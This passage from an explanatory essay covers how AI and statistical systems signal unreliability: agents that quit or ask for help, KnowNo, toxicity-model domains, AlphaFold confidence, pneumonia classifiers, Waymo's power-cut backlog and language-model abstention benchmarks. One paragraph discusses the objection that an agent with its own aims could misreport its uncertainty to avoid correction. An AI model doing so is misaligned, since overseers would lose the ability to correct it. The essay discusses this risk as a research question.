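Safety improved more in the proprietary models (versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT), by an average of 0.64, though some of these also lost more helpfulness. Plaut, who worked on the study, concludes that the models already had some ability to recognise risky situations and that a prompt was enough to bring it out.

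The study has no control prompt that urges the agent to be careful without mentioning quitting, though Plaut says the team plans to add one. The longer instructions urge care and also mention quitting, so the agents may have become safer by choosing better actions instead of by stopping. As with abstention, a second useful control would stop the agent at random, as often as it quit on its own. If the agent chose well when to quit, random stopping should reduce helpfulness more.

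The results also come from a single set of simulated tasks, and a language model did the scoring. The agents quit because of an instruction rather than a threshold on any measured signal, so the experiment gives little evidence about which internal signal they relied on.

### Asking when several plans are plausible

Asking a question can let an agent finish a task it would otherwise abandon. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a metal bowl and a plastic bowl on the table. A language model lists several possible next actions and gives each a probability. KnowNo keeps every action whose probability passes a cut-off. If only one is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks a person to choose.

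With a cut-off of 0.2, for example, the robot would ask for help if the two bowls had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, but act if they had 0.9 and 0.05. Conformal prediction sets the cut-off using scenarios for which the right action is known. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences of actions, because if the list had an independent 90% chance of including a right action at each of ten steps, it would include one at all ten only 35% of the time.

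KnowNo's guarantee, like other conformal guarantees, can fail in a different environment, where the right action may have too low a probability to stay on the list. In an extreme case, the CoinRun agent might give nearly all its probability to running right. Only that action would then pass the cut-off, so KnowNo would not ask for help.

### Objections to relying on requests for help

People have limited time to answer agents' questions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and asks about 1% of them, a person who can answer 200 questions a day can supervise 20 agents, but only two if the agents ask about 10%. Plaut accepts that asking for help may become impractical when there are too many agents for each supervisor, but argues that it needs far less attention than watching every action. He also argues that people should not deploy agents in high-stakes work if they cannot at least partly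 supervise them. Because commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway, he also studies agents that have to be cautious on their own.

An agent could reduce the load on its mentor by learning from the answers. In the CoinRun tests, the agent carried nothing over between levels, so asking about a moved coin in one level did not help it in the next. Plaut lists learning from the mentor's demonstrations as future work.

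Answers may also come too late. Plaut proposes that the agent do nothing, or follow some safe fallback, until help arrives. This suits an agent about to send an email better than one driving in fast traffic, where stopping can be dangerous too.

Plaut accepts a more basic objection, that an agent with aims of its own could misreport its uncertainty to avoid being corrected. He proposes using requests for help during training to shape an agent that is uncertain about its objective. Such an agent has a reason to ask for help, because it learns more about what it should be doing from the answer.

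That reply assumes that training leaves the agent uncertain about the goal, which ordinary training may not do. The CoinRun agent had always been rewarded for running right, so its training gave it no reason to be uncertain. Nothing suggests that it was hiding anything from its mentor.

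## Reliability signals in deployed systems

Deployed systems encounter changes that no experimenter chose, such as a citywide power cut, so field records can reveal failures that a benchmark would miss. But these records rarely include a control group, and they often lack the correct answers for cases the system declined.

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases, answers 800 and passes 200 to a person. Later checks show that 40 of its answers were wrong, an error rate of 5%. If it would have got 100 of the other 200 wrong, its reliability signal was good at picking out hard cases. If it would have got only 10 wrong, the error rate among them would also be 5%, and the signal did no better than picking cases at random. The records look the same in both situations unless they include the answers the system would have given in the cases it passed on.

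### Toxicity models and their applicability domains

Chemists use statistical models to predict a compound's toxicity from *descriptors*, numerical properties such as size and solubility in fat. Under OECD guidance, regulators can treat such a model as valid only if it has a clearly defined *applicability domain*, the set of compounds for which its predictions count as reliable. Developers define this domain based on the compounds in the training data.

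There is no single accepted way to draw the boundary. The simplest is to find the lowest and highest values of each descriptor in the training data and accept any compound that falls within every range. This can admit compounds unlike any in the training data. For example, if all the large training molecules dissolve in fat and all the small ones don't, a large molecule that doesn't dissolve in fat is within both ranges but resembles none of the training molecules.

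*Leverage*, a measure from linear regression, takes account of how the descriptors vary together. Let each row of the matrix $X$ hold a 1 and the descriptors of one training compound, and let $x$ hold the same numbers for a new compound. Its leverage is

$$h=x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x.$$

A common rule puts a compound outside the model's domain if its leverage $h$ exceeds $3p/n$, where $n$ is the number of training compounds and $p$ is the number of coefficients in the model. Suppose a model has one descriptor and a constant term, so $p=2$, and the descriptor has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 across 50 training compounds. A compound with descriptor value $x$ then has leverage $\frac{1}{50}+\frac{(x-2)^2}{50}$. The cut-off is 0.12, so the domain runs from about −0.2 to 4.2.

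If the linear relationship holds everywhere, the prediction error has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1+h}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise in the measurements. In this example that is 1% above $\sigma$ at the centre of the domain and 6% above it at the edge, so under this assumption crossing the boundary changes the prediction error very little. The greater danger outside the domain is that the relationship itself changes, which the formula does not account for. Larger molecules, for example, might do harm by a different mechanism.

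A model can also mispredict compounds inside its applicability domain, the region where the training data offers some support for a prediction. For example, two mirror-image molecules can have identical descriptors but act differently in the body. Only laboratory tests can show how large the errors are inside and outside the domain.

### AlphaFold's confidence in each part of a protein

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids, which are called *residues* when they are part of a chain. It gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100, the *pLDDT*. This score is a prediction of the lDDT, which measures how well a predicted structure preserves the distances between neighbouring atoms. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* explains that the lDDT averages the percentages of these distances that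 are right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If the four percentages are 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%, the lDDT is 77.5.

AlphaFold uses a small network to compute a confidence score for each residue from its final activations for that residue, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). During training, this network learns to predict the lDDT, a measure of how closely AlphaFold's structure matches the experimental one around each residue. The network is much like a probe, except that it predicts a degree of accuracy rather than whether an answer is right or wrong.

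AlphaFold 3 needed a different procedure to train its confidence network. The model builds a structure by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step, but ordinary training covers only one step at a time, so it produces no finished structure to check for errors. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes running a shortened version of the whole process during training and teaching the confidence network to predict the errors in the result.

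The score is well calibrated on new proteins of the usual kind. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, compared it with the measured lDDT on 2.8 million residues from recently solved structures that they had held out. The best straight line through the results was

$$\text{lDDT}=0.967\times\text{pLDDT}+1.9,$$

so residues with a confidence of 90 had an average lDDT of about 89. The correlation was 0.73, which leaves nearly half of the variation in accuracy unexplained. These proteins were also ones whose structures laboratories had managed to determine, as were those in the training data.

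Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues take an AlphaFold confidence score above 70 to mean that the protein's backbone is generally correct, and a score above 90 to mean high accuracy. In human proteins, 58% of residues scored above 70 and 36% above 90. Many of the residues below 70 probably have no fixed structure to predict. In a test on proteins with known disordered regions, low scores identified those regions with an AUROC of 0.90, so a low score can be a useful sign of disorder.

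Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, measured how far residues lay from their positions in crystal structures.

| Confidence | Median error | Share of residues more than 2 Å out |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

For comparison, two crystal structures of the same protein typically differ by 0.3 Å. The confidence score estimates only local accuracy, so it is not designed to detect some of the larger errors. If AlphaFold predicts two halves of a protein correctly but joins them at the wrong angle, many residues will be far from their true positions even though the distances between neighbours are right. But Terwilliger and colleagues also found local mistakes, including six consecutive residues that scored above 90 but did not match the experimental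 data.

### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two quite different folds, for example when the temperature changes or another molecule binds to them. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024) tested 92 of these proteins. They generated more than 280,000 structures using several versions of AlphaFold and two methods to vary its predictions. Together, these structures included both folds for only 32 of the proteins, although AlphaFold 2's training data probably included both folds for all 92.

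Selecting structures by confidence made the results worse. About 30% of all structures from AF-cluster, the method that found the most second folds, matched neither known fold. Among those ranked highest by confidence, the share was nearly 70%. A few of the mismatches could be real intermediate shapes that nobody has observed, but Chakravarty and colleagues know of no experimental evidence for this.

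AF-cluster also deliberately gives AlphaFold unusually few related sequences from other organisms to compare a protein with, often ten or fewer at a time. AlphaFold's accuracy falls substantially when it has fewer than about 30. The small number of sequences might explain some of the misplaced confidence but not all of it, since Chakravarty and colleagues saw a similar trend with AlphaFold's standard settings.

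Some researchers think that AlphaFold has memorised some structures from its training data. In one test, they used the tail end of the bacterial protein RfaH, which can form helices within the whole protein but folds into a sheet on its own. Given only the tail's sequence, AlphaFold wrongly predicted helices in all 25 attempts. Linking a sequence to a memorised structure is a useful shortcut for the many proteins that have one main fold. But AlphaFold found the right alternative structure for only one of seven proteins whose alternative structures were not in the training data.

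AlphaFold 3's scores may have a similar weakness. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026) reports a test in which researchers mutated 15 fold-switching proteins at positions known to trigger the switch. The predicted structures changed little, and the score AlphaFold 3 uses to rank its predictions stayed high, until the mutations affected about 40% of residues.

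A check that does not use AlphaFold's activations might catch errors that AlphaFold's confidence score misses. *Fold or flop* (Sarti and Cazals, 2026) presents one that compares how closely residues pack together with the packing in plausible and implausible examples. It gives low scores to some physically implausible shapes, such as very long, sharply bent helices, which AlphaFold often predicts with a confidence above 70. Sarti and Cazals could not measure the check's accuracy in the usual way because their labels were incomplete and partly wrong.

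Such shapes appear rare. A simpler geometric test found about 20,000 residues in implausible bends or twists among AlphaFold's predictions for human proteins. That is roughly 0.2% of the 10.5 million residues that Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues predicted, though the test detects only a few kinds of error.

### Pneumonia models at a different hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the study behind the hospital-recognising classifier that Geirhos and colleagues describe. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. The X-rays came from archives, so no doctor acted on the predictions, but the study does test the effect of moving a model between real hospitals.

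The table gives the models' AUROCs for separating patients with pneumonia from those without.

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on pooled data from the two sources and 0.815 on data from Indiana. When tested on each training source separately, it scored only 0.733 and 0.805. The pooled figure was misleadingly high because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1% of those from the NIH. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the X-rays with the label, and the NIH about 80% of those without it. Scoring every Mount Sinai X-ray high and every NIH X-ray low would give an AUROC equal to the average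 of those two shares, or about 0.86, without using any information about the patient's lungs.

Zech and colleagues then controlled the pneumonia rates by choosing which X-rays to include. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on pooled data and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, it rose to 0.899 on pooled data but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is strong evidence that the models exploited the difference between hospitals, which made them less accurate elsewhere.

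Training at a single hospital might not prevent the problem. Another network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its inpatient ones every time, and the two groups had pneumonia rates of 33% and 41%. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital stored one kind of image with its colours inverted. A model could also learn to associate portable scanners with sicker patients. That shortcut might work at every hospital, in which case testing at a new one would not expose it.

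The models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated on patients from the other hospital. A well-calibrated model has a slope of 1 on a plot of actual against predicted risk. The slope was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model on NIH patients and 10.4 for the NIH model on Mount Sinai patients.

One fixed threshold would not have worked with such probabilities, and Zech and colleagues instead set a new threshold on each test set to catch 95% of the pneumonia cases. This requires labelled X-rays from every hospital. In Indiana, the model trained on both sources caught 38 of 39 cases at its threshold but also flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia. Only 1.3% of the flagged patients had the disease. The AUROC estimate for Indiana is also imprecise because there were only 39 cases, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.89.

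### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over.

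Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and that 1,000 cars normally send 10 a minute. In a power cut, each car reaches a dark junction every five minutes and sends a request at one in ten of them, which adds 20 requests a minute. The queue then grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits 15 minutes for an answer.

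The mathematical results on asking for help do not cover this situation. Plaut and colleagues limit how many requests one agent makes over time, but not how many a fleet makes in the same minute. Chow's rule assumes a fixed penalty for abstaining, but in San Francisco each request raised the penalty for the next one. If the penalty for asking is 1% of the penalty for an error, a car should ask whenever it is less than 99% sure. If a long queue raises that figure to 5%, the car should ask only when it is less than 95% sure.

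The requests also depended on a network connection, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights. It also warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake or a fire. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention the networks. More staff would not have helped if the cars could not reach them.

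Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Its remedy is to give every car information about regional power cuts so that the car can cross dark junctions more decisively. A car might not get this information from its own sensors, because a dark traffic light looks much the same whether one junction or a third of the city has lost power.

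Whether the cars should request confirmation less often depends on how useful the requests were. A car that requests confirmation presumably already has a plan, so Waymo could count how often staff approved it. If staff nearly always approved the plan, most of the requests were unnecessary, but if they often changed it, the requests prevented mistakes that will become more common when the cars send fewer. Waymo's account includes neither the approval rate nor the number of errors at the 7,000 junctions.

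### Wrong answers and abstentions in current language models

Published figures for language models come mostly from benchmarks, because nobody marks the answers that millions of users receive. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Unlike the questions in AbstentionBench, these all have known answers, so a model gains nothing by abstaining on everything. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, awards 1 point for a right answer, deducts 1 for a wrong answer and gives 0 for an abstention. Overall scores range from −100 to 100. The best model at the time, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero.

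The leading scores in October 2026 are much higher. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46. Version 1.1 drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions do not explain the rise.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not right. Abstentions and partly right answers make up the rest. If $s$ is the net score and $r$ the hallucination rate, the percentage of right answers is

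$$a=\frac{s+100r}{1+r}.$$

Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and abstained or was only partly right on the other third or so. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong, which leaves only 10% for abstentions and partial answers.

Whether Fable or Carbon is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. With no penalty, Fable scores 68 and Carbon 59. With a penalty of 5 points per error, Carbon scores about 36 and Fable −42. Carbon scores higher once the penalty exceeds roughly half a point.

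The hallucination rate alone can mislead, because abstentions lower it. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on v1.1, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, so it must have got fewer than half the questions right. On another edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, so it must have given no complete answer to 99% of the questions it did not get right. GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score on that edition, 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1.

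Even a benchmark with an answer key lacks some evidence about declined questions. In this case, nobody recorded what Carbon would have answered. Under this scoring rule, abstaining is right only when an answer has less than a 50% chance of being correct. If Carbon would have got most of the declined questions right, it was too cautious and would have scored higher by answering them.

Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions and kept the rest private. Across 86 models, the average difference in score between the two sets was only 0.2 points, so the models had probably not memorised the public ones. But both sets contain the same kind of factual question, so the scores do not show whether a model would abstain equally well on questions about a company's internal documents.

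### Who finds the errors, and when

| System | Who can check the signal | When an error comes to light | Whether the threshold changes between sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity model | A regulator, before use | When a laboratory tests the compound, if one ever does | The domain stays fixed until developers revise the model |
| AlphaFold | A biologist with experimental data | When someone determines the structure, often never | The cut-offs of 70 and 90 apply to all proteins |
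| Pneumonia model | Researchers with labelled X-rays | When someone compares the score with the radiologist's report | Zech and colleagues set it again for every test set |
| Robotaxi | Remote staff, while the car waits | Within minutes if the car blocks traffic | Waymo changed the whole fleet's behaviour after the power cut |
| Language model | A testing company with an answer key | At once in a benchmark, perhaps never for a user | The model decides when to abstain |

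Robotaxis come closest to meeting Kahneman and Klein's condition of quick, clear feedback, but only when they request help too often, which causes a visible queue. A car that requests help too rarely may cross a hundred junctions safely before anything goes wrong, and its operator could take that as evidence that the new threshold is right. An experiment would reveal a confident mistake by AlphaFold, but people use AlphaFold largely to avoid doing experiments, and a high confidence score gives them less reason to do one.

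Zech and colleagues could reset the threshold for each site because every X-ray already had a label. A hospital in daily use may follow up only the patients its model flags, so it can count the false alarms but not the missed cases, and it needs both to set a threshold. To estimate the missed cases, it would also have to check a random sample of the patients the model cleared. In Indiana, where about 1% of X-rays showed pneumonia, a random sample of 1,000 from the whole population would contain only about ten cases, and a sample of the same size from the cleared patients would contain fewer.
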